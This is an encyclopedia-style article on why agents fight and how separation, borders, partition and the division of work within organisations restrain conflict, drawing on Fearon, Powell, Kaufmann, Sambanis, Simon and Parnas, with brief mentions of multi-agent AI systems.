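# Restraints on conflict between agents: separation, limits on communication, exit and institutional checks

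## Why agents fight when agreement would be cheaper

Restraints on conflict are features of a situation that make fighting between agents rarer or less damaging without changing the agents' goals. Examples include a border between two hostile states, a court, a tenant's right to give notice, and a rule that stops two feuding departments from interfering with each other's budgets. The subject belongs mostly to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and to political science and the study of organisations. The main kinds of restraint are separation, limits on communication, exit, and institutions.

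An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of its own goals, such as a person, group, firm, state or AI program. Conflict is a contest in which agents spend or destroy value to get their way, so that some agreement would have left all of them better off. Two people who want the same house are in conflict if they sue each other for three years and spend half its price on lawyers, but they merely disagree if one outbids the other, since that wastes nothing. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the word broadly enough to include the exhaustion of a common resource, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

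Conflict also differs from miscoordination, in which agents want the same thing and fail to get it. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Neither model could gain by blocking the vehicle, so a common rule would have solved the problem. Conflict is harder to solve this way because at least one agent gains by breaking the rule.

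### The deal both sides should prefer

Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the gain each side expects from a fight explains very little about why they fight. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, so they should be able to agree on roughly what the fight would have given each of them and avoid those losses.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Together they expect only 80, because fighting costs them 20 in total. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *a* and *b*, both prefer a split to fighting when A's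 share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, which is called the bargaining range.

The width of that range is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting. If fighting cost each side only 2, the range would shrink to the splits between 58 and 62. A restraint that only lowers these costs leaves less room for agreement and may lead to more fights.

Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. There is some true probability that A wins, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. The parties can divide the prize finely, or make up the difference in money or favours. Fearon also sets aside leaders who miscalculate out of pride or confusion, and leaders who start wars whose burden falls on other people. Both surely cause wars, but it is harder to explain why agents without either defect would fight.

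### Why rational agents miss it

One reason agents fight, according to Fearon, is that each has private information and reasons to hide or exaggerate it. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A holds out for 50 and B for 60, so no division satisfies both. Two rational sides that pooled what they knew could arrive at one estimate and find a division they both preferred to fighting, but their reasons to hide or exaggerate make this difficult. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but a bare claim of strength would not have convinced Russia's leaders, and revealing the war plan as proof would have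 ruined the plan.

Two sides can agree exactly on their relative strength and still fight if one is unsure how much the other would suffer. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and both know that A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight. Fighting would do A damage worth 10, so A expects a fight to be worth 50. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that fighting would do B damage worth 30, and a 40 per cent chance that the damage would be only 10. B knows which is true, so it expects a fight to be worth 10 in the first case and 30 in the second. A can make one demand, which B must accept or resist. B would accept a demand for 70 in either case, but would accept a demand for 90 only in the first. Demanding 90 therefore gives A an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, which is more than 70. So A demands 90 and runs a 40 per cent risk of a fight that both would rather have avoided.

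If A asks whether B dreads fighting, a B that does has every reason to deny it. Fearon shows that in a model of this kind, announcements that carry no penalty change neither the demand nor the risk of war.[^1] B can make its resolve believable by doing something that a weaker B would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such actions tend to make war more likely.

Even fully informed agents may fight, because they may be unable to commit to peace. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer a quiet life to a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can trust the other's. In the worked example, suppose striking first raises A's chance of winning to 0.75, and letting B strike first cuts it to 0.45. A now needs 65 to stay peaceful and B needs 45. These add up to 110, so no division of the prize of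 100 can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has started many wars. European leaders in July 1914 believed that attacking first gave an extreme advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept and makes every other obstacle to agreement worse.

Shifts in power are more dangerous. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts can cause fighting even when all sides have complete information. For example, a prize of 100 now arrives every year for four years. The winner of a fight takes all the remaining prizes, and each side bears the same one-off cost of 10. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and will fall to 0.3 next year.

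- If A fights now, it expects 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230.
- If A waits, the most it can receive this year is the whole 100. From next year B could expect 0.7 × 300 − 10 = 200 by fighting for what remains, so B will never leave A more than 100 of the last 300. Waiting brings A 200 at best.

A attacks, even though both sides would prefer a steady split of 60 to 40. That split would have given A 240 and B 160 over the four years, and B expects only 150 from a fight today. B would gladly promise to keep to the split, but A would be foolish to believe it, because B will do better by breaking the promise as soon as it is strong. Under Powell's general condition, peace breaks down when the rise in what the growing side can secure by force is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. Here B's position rises by 50, from 150 to 200, and the surplus is only 20.

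Powell thinks that the inability to commit to a settlement explains long wars better than secrecy about strength and resolve does. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. Secrecy also has trouble explaining Britain's decision to fight in 1939, because its government became less willing to grant what Hitler wanted as it became more certain what that was.

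Fearon's remaining reason for fighting is that some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, cannot be divided. He found this reason less convincing, since rivals can pay each other off, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A and B draw lots for their prize of 100 and A has a 0.6 chance of winning, they can expect 60 and 40, which is better for both than the 50 and 30 they expect from a fight. But if B loses the draw, it can either concede and get nothing or fight and expect 30. Powell's version is more persuasive, and it shifts the question from the nature of the prize to whether anything will hold the loser to the result.

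*War Is in the Error Term* presents Fearon's conditions as necessary but not sufficient for war, so that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the account of shifting power does not specify how fighting resolves the inability to commit. Both objections seem fair, and Fearon offers the historical cases as illustrations of plausibility, not as tests. The theory is more convincing as an account of what makes fights more or less likely, which is what a study of restraints needs. It also does not depend on the agents being states. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, traces costly conflict between advanced AI systems to the same causes and adds the case of agents that bind themselves to incompatible demands.

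### Two dilemmas

The commitment problem has a famous miniature, the prisoner's dilemma. In the story told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same terms. Confess while your partner stays silent, and you go free while your partner serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole; if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent is "cooperating" with the partner and confessing is "defecting". With points in place of prison terms, the usual figures are these:

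| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs to make this choice. Talking beforehand does not remove the problem, because each would still gain by breaking a promise to cooperate. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values, but when the same players meet repeatedly, it also matters that taking turns to exploit each other averages 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

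The game dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play a version of it a hundred times. The players did not always defect, although standard theory had suggested they would. John Nash, whose idea of equilibrium the experiment was testing, replied that the result did not show defection to be a mistake in a game played only once. Several restraints on conflict rely on this difference between a single meeting and a long relationship.

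The security dilemma can arise between agents who want only to be left alone, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would like to exploit the other. Fearon, citing earlier work by John Herz and Robert Jervis, describes it as a problem in which one state's efforts to protect itself can make another state less safe. For example, A buys rifles because it fears a raid. B sees the rifles but can't tell that A bought them out of fear, so B buys rifles too, which gives A more reason to fear a raid.

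Fearon is right that this spiral does not by itself explain a war, since two frightened states should still prefer a deal to a fight. But it does contribute to the other causes of war. Uncertainty about motives makes the spiral worse, and the new weapons may favour whoever attacks first. The spiral also makes peace expensive. Powell points out that a state may choose war when the cost of deterring an attack year after year exceeds the expected cost of eliminating the threat.

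### Where restraints act, and what sharing does to them

Separation gives agents fewer occasions to fight and less to gain from winning, because agents that seldom interact have less to take from each other. Limits on communication can block threats and bluffs, but also facts that might reveal a deal. An exit option limits how badly an agent will let itself be treated, so a player who can leave with 2 need not stay in mutual defection for 1. Institutions change the payoffs. A fine of 3 for each defection would reduce the 5 in the table to 2 and the 1 to −2, so cooperating would give a higher payoff whatever the other player did.

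Many agents lack their own territory, means or somewhere else to go, though all of this is easiest to picture with agents who have them. They depend instead on a shared system, which is a body, machine, budget or codebase that several agents rely on and can each alter, but cannot divide or leave without loss. The genes in one organism share such a system, as do the competing interests of one person. AI agents now share them too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that set three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages.

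There is reason to expect every restraint to weaken when agents share something they all need. A program can't be divided between agents if each has orders to change all of it. Blocking messages achieves little when agents can still affect each other by altering what they all depend on. An agent that leaves gives up the thing it needs. Agents may also be able to interfere with the enforcer meant to restrain them if it runs on the same machine or depends on the same budget.

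But sharing a system also makes fights more harmful, since damage to the system hurts everyone who relies on it. If each side lost 30 instead of 10 by fighting over the prize of 100, A would expect 30 and B would expect 10, and the bargaining range would widen to between 30 and 90. Agents in a shared system may therefore have more room to agree than strangers do, but fewer ways to hold each other to an agreement.

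[^1]: The proof covers equilibria in which A does not pick randomly among demands. Fearon notes that cheap talk can matter in some other bargaining settings, and that reputation can make statements more credible when similar disputes are likely enough to recur.

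## Separation in space: distance, borders and partition

Agents that do not share a body, a machine or a budget can often avoid fights by keeping apart. Separation means dividing space, resources or tasks so that one agent's actions affect another less. In space, distance weakens an attack before it arrives, and a recognised border lets both sides know in advance which of them should give way. Governments and mediators have relied on both to end civil wars, but the results have been much less clear-cut than the theory.

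### Distance weakens attack

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that the farther from home a country fights, the less of its military power it can use. He called this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes his diagram as a line with one country at each end. Each country's power is greatest at home and slopes down towards the other.

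Suppose two countries each have a strength of 100, and one holds a prize worth 100 that the other wants. An attacker loses 20 per cent of its remaining strength for each unit of distance it travels. Its chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength at the place where they fight, and attacking reduces its payoff by 35.

| Distance | Attacker's strength on arrival | Chance of winning | Expected gain from attacking |
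|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 15 |
| 1 | 80 | 44% | 9 |
| 2 | 64 | 39% | 4 |
| 3 | 51 | 34% | −1 |

The holder would have to give up about 15 at distance 0 to make an attack pointless, but nothing at distance 3, even though neither side has disarmed and the prize is worth just as much. Distance also eases the security dilemma, because weapons that protect a country at home frighten a distant country less than a nearby one.

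This protection has limits. A country with a strength of 200 would still have 102 at distance 3, and could expect to gain about 16 by attacking. Three units of distance therefore offset no more than roughly a doubling of strength. Better transport has the same effect as moving the countries closer together. If an attacker lost only 5 per cent of its strength per unit of distance, it could expect to gain by attacking at distances up to about 12, instead of just under 3. Boulding thought that aircraft and missiles had flattened the gradient in this way. An attacker can also shorten the distance by building bases near its target.

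The gradient complicates an old dispute about whether countries are more likely to clash when they are equally strong or when one is much stronger. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that scholars on both sides have generally overlooked it. In the example, the two countries are equally strong at home, but at distance 3 each is about twice as strong as the other when fighting on its own ground. Comparing only their strength at home would miss that any actual battle would be lopsided.

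### A border settles who yields

Neighbours cannot rely on distance, so they need another way to decide who gets what. The biologist John Maynard Smith developed the hawk-dove game in the 1970s to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so often settle contests without using them. Two animals want a prize worth 2. Each can play hawk and fight for it, or play dove and make a show but back off if the other fights. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury worth −6, so each can expect (2 − 6)/2 = −2. Two doves share the prize.

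| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **You play hawk** | −2 | 2 |
| **You play dove** | 0 | 1 |

A lone hawk outscores the doves around it, and a lone dove outscores the hawks around it, so the mix settles where the two do equally well. If a share *h* of moves are hawkish, playing hawk yields −2*h* + 2(1 − *h*) on average, and playing dove yields 1 − *h*. These are equal when *h* is one third. Two hawks then meet in one encounter in nine, and each player averages two thirds of a point.

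If one of the two was always there first, and everyone follows the rule "owner fights, intruder yields", there are no fights, and a player who is the owner half the time averages 1. Nobody gains by breaking the rule, even without police. An intruder who fights gets −2 instead of 0, and an owner who plays dove gets 1 instead of 2. The rule doesn't have to be fair, either. In this simple game, the opposite rule, that owners yield to intruders, would hold just as well.

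But both players have to agree on who the owner is. When each believes they are the owner, they fight, and if this happens in more than one encounter in nine, the rule causes more fights than having no rule. Each player would still do best to follow the rule until the share reached one in five, because standing your ground is worthwhile as long as the other side fights back less than a third of the time. A vague border can therefore cause more fights than no border, even when neither side would gain by ignoring it.

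Many borders follow rivers and coasts partly because these lines are easy to recognize. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that two sides who cannot negotiate openly tend to settle on a line that stands out, because each expects the other to notice it too. A conspicuous line also gives both sides somewhere to stop. An army that gives up a river may have no obvious line to defend next, so even a small enemy advance across it can matter far more than the ground taken.

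Borders also affect what agents can get by negotiating. Theories of bargaining usually start from a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch pointed out that this point is not fixed if one side can damage what the other would fall back on, a difficulty John Nash had raised in 1953. Critch proposed that the boundaries of living things, such as those around a body, a home or a national territory, could set the disagreement point.

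Suppose two farmers can earn 40 each by working alone, or 100 between them by working together. If their fields are safe, they can divide the extra 20 equally and take 50 each. Now suppose A can ruin B's crop, which would leave B with 10 and cost A 5. If they fail to agree and A carries out the threat, A gets 35 and B gets 10, so an equal division of the extra 55 from working together gives A 62.5 and B 37.5. A profits from the threat without carrying it out, which gives B a reason to find a threat of its own. A boundary that protected both fields would make it pointless to look for such threats.

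Critch's proposal, offered as an idea for research, identifies where bargaining should start but doesn't explain why anyone would respect the boundary. Distance can give them a reason, and so can the ownership rule, provided both sides think the boundary is in the same place.

### Mixed neighbourhoods and unclear lines

If unclear ownership causes fights, violence between ethnic groups should cluster where each group is large enough to claim territory but too mixed with others for the claims to be settled. Lim, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2007), in *Global pattern formation and ethnic/cultural violence*, built a model on this idea. Its simulated people move to be near their own kind, so small patches merge into larger ones. Groups that mix thoroughly are not big enough to treat a street or square as their own, and groups that live far apart can each run their own affairs. The model predicts violence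 between these extremes, where a group can impose its customs on public places but outsiders keep breaking them.

To test this, Lim and colleagues used census figures for Yugoslavia from 1991 and India from 2001 to find patches where one group was surrounded or partly surrounded by others. They then compared the locations of these patches with reports of violence in books, newspapers and online sources. According to iRevolutions' *Crisis Mapping and Agent Based Models* (2009), the correlation was 0.89 for Yugoslavia and 0.98 for India. The Yugoslav result hardly changed when the researchers varied the patch width from 18 to 60 kilometres. Patches narrower than about 10 kilometres or wider than about 100 seemed safer.

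The model's two routes to peace are mixing groups more thoroughly and making the boundaries between them clearer. Clearer boundaries don't have to mean new countries. National Geographic's *Predicting ethnic violence* notes that they don't have to block trade either, as long as each group can keep its way of life.

The correlations are impressive, but because Yugoslavia and India both had violence, they show only that the model can predict where violence breaks out, not whether it will. Yugoslavia's settlement pattern had changed slowly over decades, most of them peaceful, so it can't explain why war came in 1991. The model also assumes that medium-sized patches are dangerous, so even a perfect match between the maps would not explain why people in those patches fight. Nils Weidmann and Monica Duffy Toft criticised the study in a 2010 comment.

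A fairer test needs a mixed country that stayed at peace. *Good Fences* (2014), by Alex Rutherford and colleagues, including Bar-Yam, applies the model to Switzerland. Mountains and lakes divide many of the country's language groups, and canton borders often divide Catholics from Protestants. The researchers found only one region where a mountain range was too porous to keep the language groups apart. That region had seen violence, which led to the creation of a new canton, Jura. One country is a small sample, and Switzerland's wealth and good government may also help explain its peace, but the case shows that internal borders can be enough to prevent violence.

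In simulations of cities, the link between separation and violence is less simple. Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues (2014) built a model of Jerusalem from data on who lived where, fitted it to past violence in the city, and tested different ways of dividing the city. Less contact between the groups generally meant less violence, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on how hostile the groups were at the start. In a simulation of Baghdad by Weidmann and Idean Salehyan (2013), attacks drove people out of mixed districts, which left the attackers with fewer targets within reach. A segregated city may therefore be calm because earlier violence has already driven people out of its mixed districts.

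### Does partition keep the peace?

Partition divides a country's territory between separate governments, usually after a war. Kaufmann (1996), in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars*, made the best-known argument for separating the population as well. He argued that peace can last after an ethnic war only if the groups live apart in areas they can defend. People who live among their enemies are easy to attack and hard to rescue, which gives both sides a reason to strike first. Separation removes much of this danger, but a new border does not reduce the killing if the groups remain intermingled. Kaufmann therefore wanted outside powers to protect people as they moved instead of trying to restore mixed states. He did not think each area needed to become a sovereign state.

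Kaufmann and his allies relied on a handful of cases. Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, gathered data on 125 civil wars since 1944, of which 21 involved a partition. War was under way again within two years in 5 of those 21 cases, or 24 per cent. The figure for wars without partition was 27 of 104, or 26 per cent, but that includes eight wars that had never stopped. Without those eight, it was 19 of 96, or 20 per cent. On either count, the rates with and without partition were similar.

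Sambanis then controlled for the number of people each war had killed or displaced, how it had ended, the country's ethnic make-up and several other differences. Partition after an ethnic war appeared to lower the chance of two years without war by about 3 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 37 points to a rise of 30. The data do not support Kaufmann, but they are too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

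Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, argued that such comparisons group together different arrangements. In a full partition, the breakaway region becomes a sovereign state. In a de facto separation, it governs itself behind a ceasefire line while the old government still claims it, as in Abkhazia. Autonomy gives a region some self-rule within the old state, and a unitary settlement puts everyone back under one government. Chapman and Roeder found that full partition was the most likely to preserve peace, while autonomy, the usual compromise, made renewed violence more likely.

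They gave several reasons for this. Once a region is independent, its leaders and the old government have fewer decisions to make together and so less to fight over. They also have to cross an international border to escalate a dispute. The old government tends to lose interest in land it no longer rules, as most Russian politicians did with neighbouring republics in the 1990s, although Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 has since weakened that example. Autonomy, by contrast, gives separatist leaders schools, budgets and a public platform while the central government keeps its claim, so both sides still think they are the owner, in the terms of the hawk-dove game.

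The statistics behind this argument are fragile. Chapman and Roeder had only seven full partitions, and peace failed after just one of them, in Palestine. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2009), in *What’s in a Line?*, reproduced their main result exactly and then changed one thing at a time:

- Chapman and Roeder had counted lesser violence as well as war. When the reanalysis counted only a return to war, the estimated benefit of partition fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.
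- Of the 72 ethnic wars in the data, only 39 were about self-determination, which is what the theory covers. The benefit was not significant among those 39 either, though a sample that small would easily miss a real effect.
- Croatia broke away from Yugoslavia in 1991 and then fought its own Serb minority until 1995. Chapman and Roeder dated the partition to 1995, so the second war did not count against it. Moving the date to 1991 cut the estimated benefit by 44 per cent and left it barely significant.

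The Croatian correction is the most damaging because it concerns fact more than method. A result that depends so heavily on the date of one partition is weak evidence.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also analyzed 145 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, using a strict list of 12 partitions and a longer list that added 10 doubtful cases. They found no significant effect of partition on the return of war with either list, and the estimated effect was harmful with one list and helpful with the other. Income and economic growth predicted peace far better than partition did.

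The two teams partly answered different questions. Chapman and Roeder asked whether the old enemies stayed at peace with each other. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also counted new wars between new groups, since partition may help cause them. Their measure is a better guide to whether a region will be peaceful, but it is a harsher test of whether a border can keep two particular enemies apart.

Both studies mainly covered the first two years after a war, which is a short time in which to judge a border. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl found no benefit over longer periods either, but their data ended in 1999. Their strict list includes South Ossetia, where war returned in 2008, and Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenian forces had taken from Azerbaijan by 1994. Azerbaijan won back much of the territory in 2020 and the rest in 2023, and nearly all the ethnic Armenians who lived there fled. In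 both cases the old state had never given up its claim, which fits Chapman and Roeder's warning about de facto separation. Northern Cyprus is also unrecognised by most of the world, but it has not had another war since 1974.

### Partition follows the worst wars

A deeper problem with all these comparisons is that countries are not partitioned at random. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl found that partition was more common after bloodier wars with more refugees, and after wars between ethnic or religious groups. If such wars are also the most likely to restart, partition will look less effective at preventing war than it is.

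Suppose that partition follows all of the worst wars and none of the others, and that without it half of the worst wars would restart, compared with a fifth of the others. If partition halved the risk, a quarter of partitioned countries would still return to war, compared with a fifth of the rest, so partition would look slightly harmful despite preventing half of the restarts. Sambanis's raw figures are almost the same, at 24 per cent and 20 per cent. They are consistent with partition working well on the hardest cases, but also with it having no effect.

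Selection can also make partition look more effective than it is. Countries that split tended to be somewhat richer than others at war, and richer countries are better at keeping the peace. Factors that had little to do with the border also helped some partitions succeed. Bangladesh and Pakistan have not fought since Bangladesh broke away in 1971, but India lies between them, so Boulding's gradient could explain their peace just as well as the partition does. In Cyprus, the Turkish army is far stronger than the Greek Cypriot forces.

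To correct for measurable differences, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl matched partitioned countries with similar ones that had stayed whole. On the strict list, the partitioned countries' chance of peace was about 33 percentage points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Among ethnic wars alone, using the longer list, the gap was 17 points and could easily have been due to chance. Many of the matches were loose because there were so few partitions.

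Matching also cannot correct for unrecorded factors, such as how much the two sides hated each other. The usual remedy is to find something that made partition more likely but had no other influence on whether war returned. Sambanis tried this in 2000, but he and Schulhofer-Wohl later concluded that the factors he chose probably influenced the return of war in other ways, and they doubted that anything suitable exists. The most defensible reading is that partition has no dependable benefit across civil wars in general, and that its effect in any particular war remains unknown.

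### What partition leaves behind

Even a partition that permanently ended the fighting could lead to more deaths than it prevented, because people have to move. When British India split in 1947, more than ten million people crossed the new borders, and at least hundreds of thousands died in massacres or on the road. Kaufmann argues that people flee anyway after enough killing, so outsiders should protect them on the way. That argument is reasonable once people are fleeing, but much weaker as a reason to start moving them. A policy of rewarding separation may also tempt an army to drive people out and then ask for a border.

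New borders also rarely produce states with only one group. A common measure of diversity is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl put it at 0.76 for Ethiopia and 0.65 for Eritrea, which left Ethiopia in 1993, so both countries remained very mixed. Bangladesh, at 0.22, became much more uniform than Pakistan, at 0.53. Remaining minorities may fear the new government as much as the seceding group feared the old one. Serbs in Croatia's Krajina region tried to secede almost as soon as Croatia had left Yugoslavia.

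Former allies can also turn on each other after separation. South Sudan separated from Sudan in 2011 after decades of war, and by the end of 2013 its leaders were fighting each other. Refugees can spread conflict to new places. Bengalis who fled East Pakistan upset the balance of population in Tripura, in north-eastern India, and helped set off an insurgency there.

Kaufmann could reply that most of these partitions failed because they did not separate the groups completely. He may be right, but Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl found few if any partitions that met all the conditions for an ideal one, so there are almost no historical cases to show whether one would work. Even where separation came closest to complete, it did not always prevent war. Ethiopians and Eritreans lived apart under governments that recognised each other, but still fought a bloody war from 1998 to 2000 over where the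 border ran.

Partition can make fighting rarer but the worst wars far more destructive. A civil war usually pits a government against rebels with fewer weapons and no air force. Partition can give both sides a treasury, a regular army and the right to buy arms abroad. India and Pakistan have fought several wars since partition in 1947, and both now have nuclear weapons.

Creating a new border may also make existing ones less secure. In *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2004), Fearon argued that since the 1950s the major powers have kept to an implicit bargain not to change borders by force, because each expects that others would do the same if it tried. He compared the bargain to an arms control agreement. If powerful states divided weaker ones whenever it seemed convenient, all states would have less reason to trust that their own borders would hold. Separatists might also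 conclude that war is the way to win recognition. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl think it plausible that Kosovo's rebels drew this conclusion after seeing other countries recognise Croatia and Bosnia.

Kaufmann doubted that many groups would start a civil war merely because another group had succeeded, given the losses such wars bring, and the research Sambanis reviewed suggests that separatism seldom spreads between countries in this way. Fearon's worry about the major powers is harder to dismiss, because a border that rests on shared expectations protects a weak state only while stronger states expect each other to respect it.

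## Separation inside organisations: dividing tasks and resources

Departments of one company usually share an owner, a payroll and often a building, so distance and borders do little to separate them. Managers can instead divide tasks and resources between them. This limits conflict by reducing interdependence, the degree to which one agent's result depends on what another does. But companies bring departments together to cooperate, and separating them gives up some of that benefit.

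### Why departments fight

March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, argued that groups in an organisation come into conflict when they feel a need to make decisions jointly but have different goals or perceptions of the facts. According to *Content and process* (2023), a review of later research in this tradition, organisations manage these differences but never fully resolve them.

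Pondy (1967), in *Organizational Conflict*, describes a production manager who has to make goods within limits of cost and time, and a marketing manager who has to sell them and keep customers satisfied. The production manager may want long runs of one model, while the marketing manager wants many models at short notice. This difference matters only because they cannot decide independently. Even with the same goals, they could clash if one expected to sell 500 units next month and the other 300.

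March and Simon counted any breakdown in the normal way of making decisions as conflict, so a deadlock between two managers over next month's schedule would qualify even if neither did anything to win. It becomes a wasteful contest once they start fighting over it. Pondy thought departments were extremely unlikely to use violence. Managers are more likely to limit and distort what they tell each other and to insist on formal procedures, which leads to late orders and poor forecasts.

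A company can reduce such conflict by using pay, hiring and training to bring its departments' goals closer together, or by making the departments less dependent on each other. Dividing the work leaves fewer decisions to make jointly, but it can make the remaining ones harder, because a department with its own tasks soon develops its own targets and its own view of the business.

### How departments depend on each other

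In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence, each needing a different kind of coordination:

- **Pooled.** Two branches of a bank may never deal with each other, but a large enough loss at one can sink both. Common rules, such as a limit on the size of loans, are usually enough to coordinate them.
- **Sequential.** A car factory's paint shop can't start until the body shop has finished. The two need a schedule, and a delay in the body shop holds up the paint shop.
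- **Reciprocal.** An airline's maintenance crews supply its flight crews with aircraft that are fit to fly, and the flight crews bring back aircraft that need repairs. No schedule can anticipate every fault, so the two groups have to keep adjusting to each other.

Constant adjustment takes more effort than any other kind of coordination, so Thompson advised organisations to put reciprocally dependent jobs in the same group first, and then to place sequentially dependent groups close together. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) quotes his assumption that the probability of conflict is directly proportional to interdependence. If so, grouping the most interdependent people under one manager also gives the people most likely to clash someone to settle their disputes.

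Interdependence creates occasions for conflict but doesn't determine how far interests clash. Flight crews and mechanics deal with each other constantly, but both want safe aircraft. Two product divisions may exchange no work and still fight over customers or investment. *Content and process* cites research by Birkinshaw and Lingblad (2005), who found that the potential for competition between units of a firm grows as their products, technologies or customers overlap.

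### Nearly independent parts

Dividing an organisation works best when most interdependence lies within its parts. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. He gave the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be almost the same temperature within hours, but the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

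The example shows that, in the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other parts affect it only through their overall state, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the temperature. Simon thought departmental boundaries worked much like the walls, because most people in an organisation communicate with only a few others. A quarrel inside one department should therefore have little immediate effect elsewhere, but a department that loses money for years will eventually affect everyone's budget.

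Suppose a project has six tasks, and a change to any one may require a change to any other. That makes 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 links for people to settle. If the designers can rearrange the work into two modules of three tasks, with three links inside each module and one between them, the total falls to 7. If each link causes a dispute in one month out of ten, the average will fall from 1.5 disputes a month to 0.7, and people working on different modules will have a dispute with each other only about once every ten months.

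Redrawing the organisation chart is not enough to cut the links among six tasks from 15 to 7. If all 15 links are real, putting the tasks into two groups of three leaves 6 links within the groups and 9 between them, and someone still has to remove 8 of those 9.

### Ways to remove the links

An organisation can reduce conflict by creating self-contained units, each with the people and equipment to do its whole job. Suppose a company makes pumps and boilers, with one design office and one factory for both. A rush order for pumps may delay a boiler. If each product has its own designers and factory floor, the two product managers no longer have to agree on whose order comes first. Jay Galbraith, who wrote on organisation design in the 1970s, recommended such units to reduce the amount of information that managers have to exchange.

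Galbraith's other way to reduce it was slack, or spare time, money or goods. Suppose a factory makes 100 units a day and customers order between 80 and 120. With no stock, a day with 120 orders leaves the sales office 20 units short, which may start an argument about overtime. A stock of 100 would cover five such days in a row. Pondy recommended inventories, looser schedules and contingency funds for the same reason. But slack tends to run out when business is bad, which is also when departments have the most to fight over.

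When two departments draw on a shared budget of 100, each has a reason to spend the money before the other does. Giving each department a separate budget of 50 removes that reason. The departments will still argue over how to divide the money, and may lobby the superiors who decide, but one argument a year usually takes less effort than one a week, as long as the losing department can't reopen the decision whenever it likes.

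Departments can also avoid having to agree on details by hiding them from each other behind an interface, a fixed set of rules for what passes between two parts. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared two ways of dividing a program that makes an index. For each line of text, the program produces every version made by moving words one at a time from the front to the end, and then sorts all the versions alphabetically.

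The conventional plan made each step, such as reading, rotating or sorting the lines, a separate module, and the modules worked directly on the same stored data. Parnas's alternative gave each module a design decision to hide. One module contained all the details of how the computer stored the text, for example, and the others could get at the text only through a few simple commands. Parnas then considered five changes that a programmer might later want to make:

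| Change | Modules affected, divided by step | Modules affected, with decisions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Whether to keep all the text in memory | All | 1 |
| How to pack characters into memory | All | 1 |
| How to store the rotated lines | 3 | 1 |
| When to sort the lines | At least 2 | 1 |

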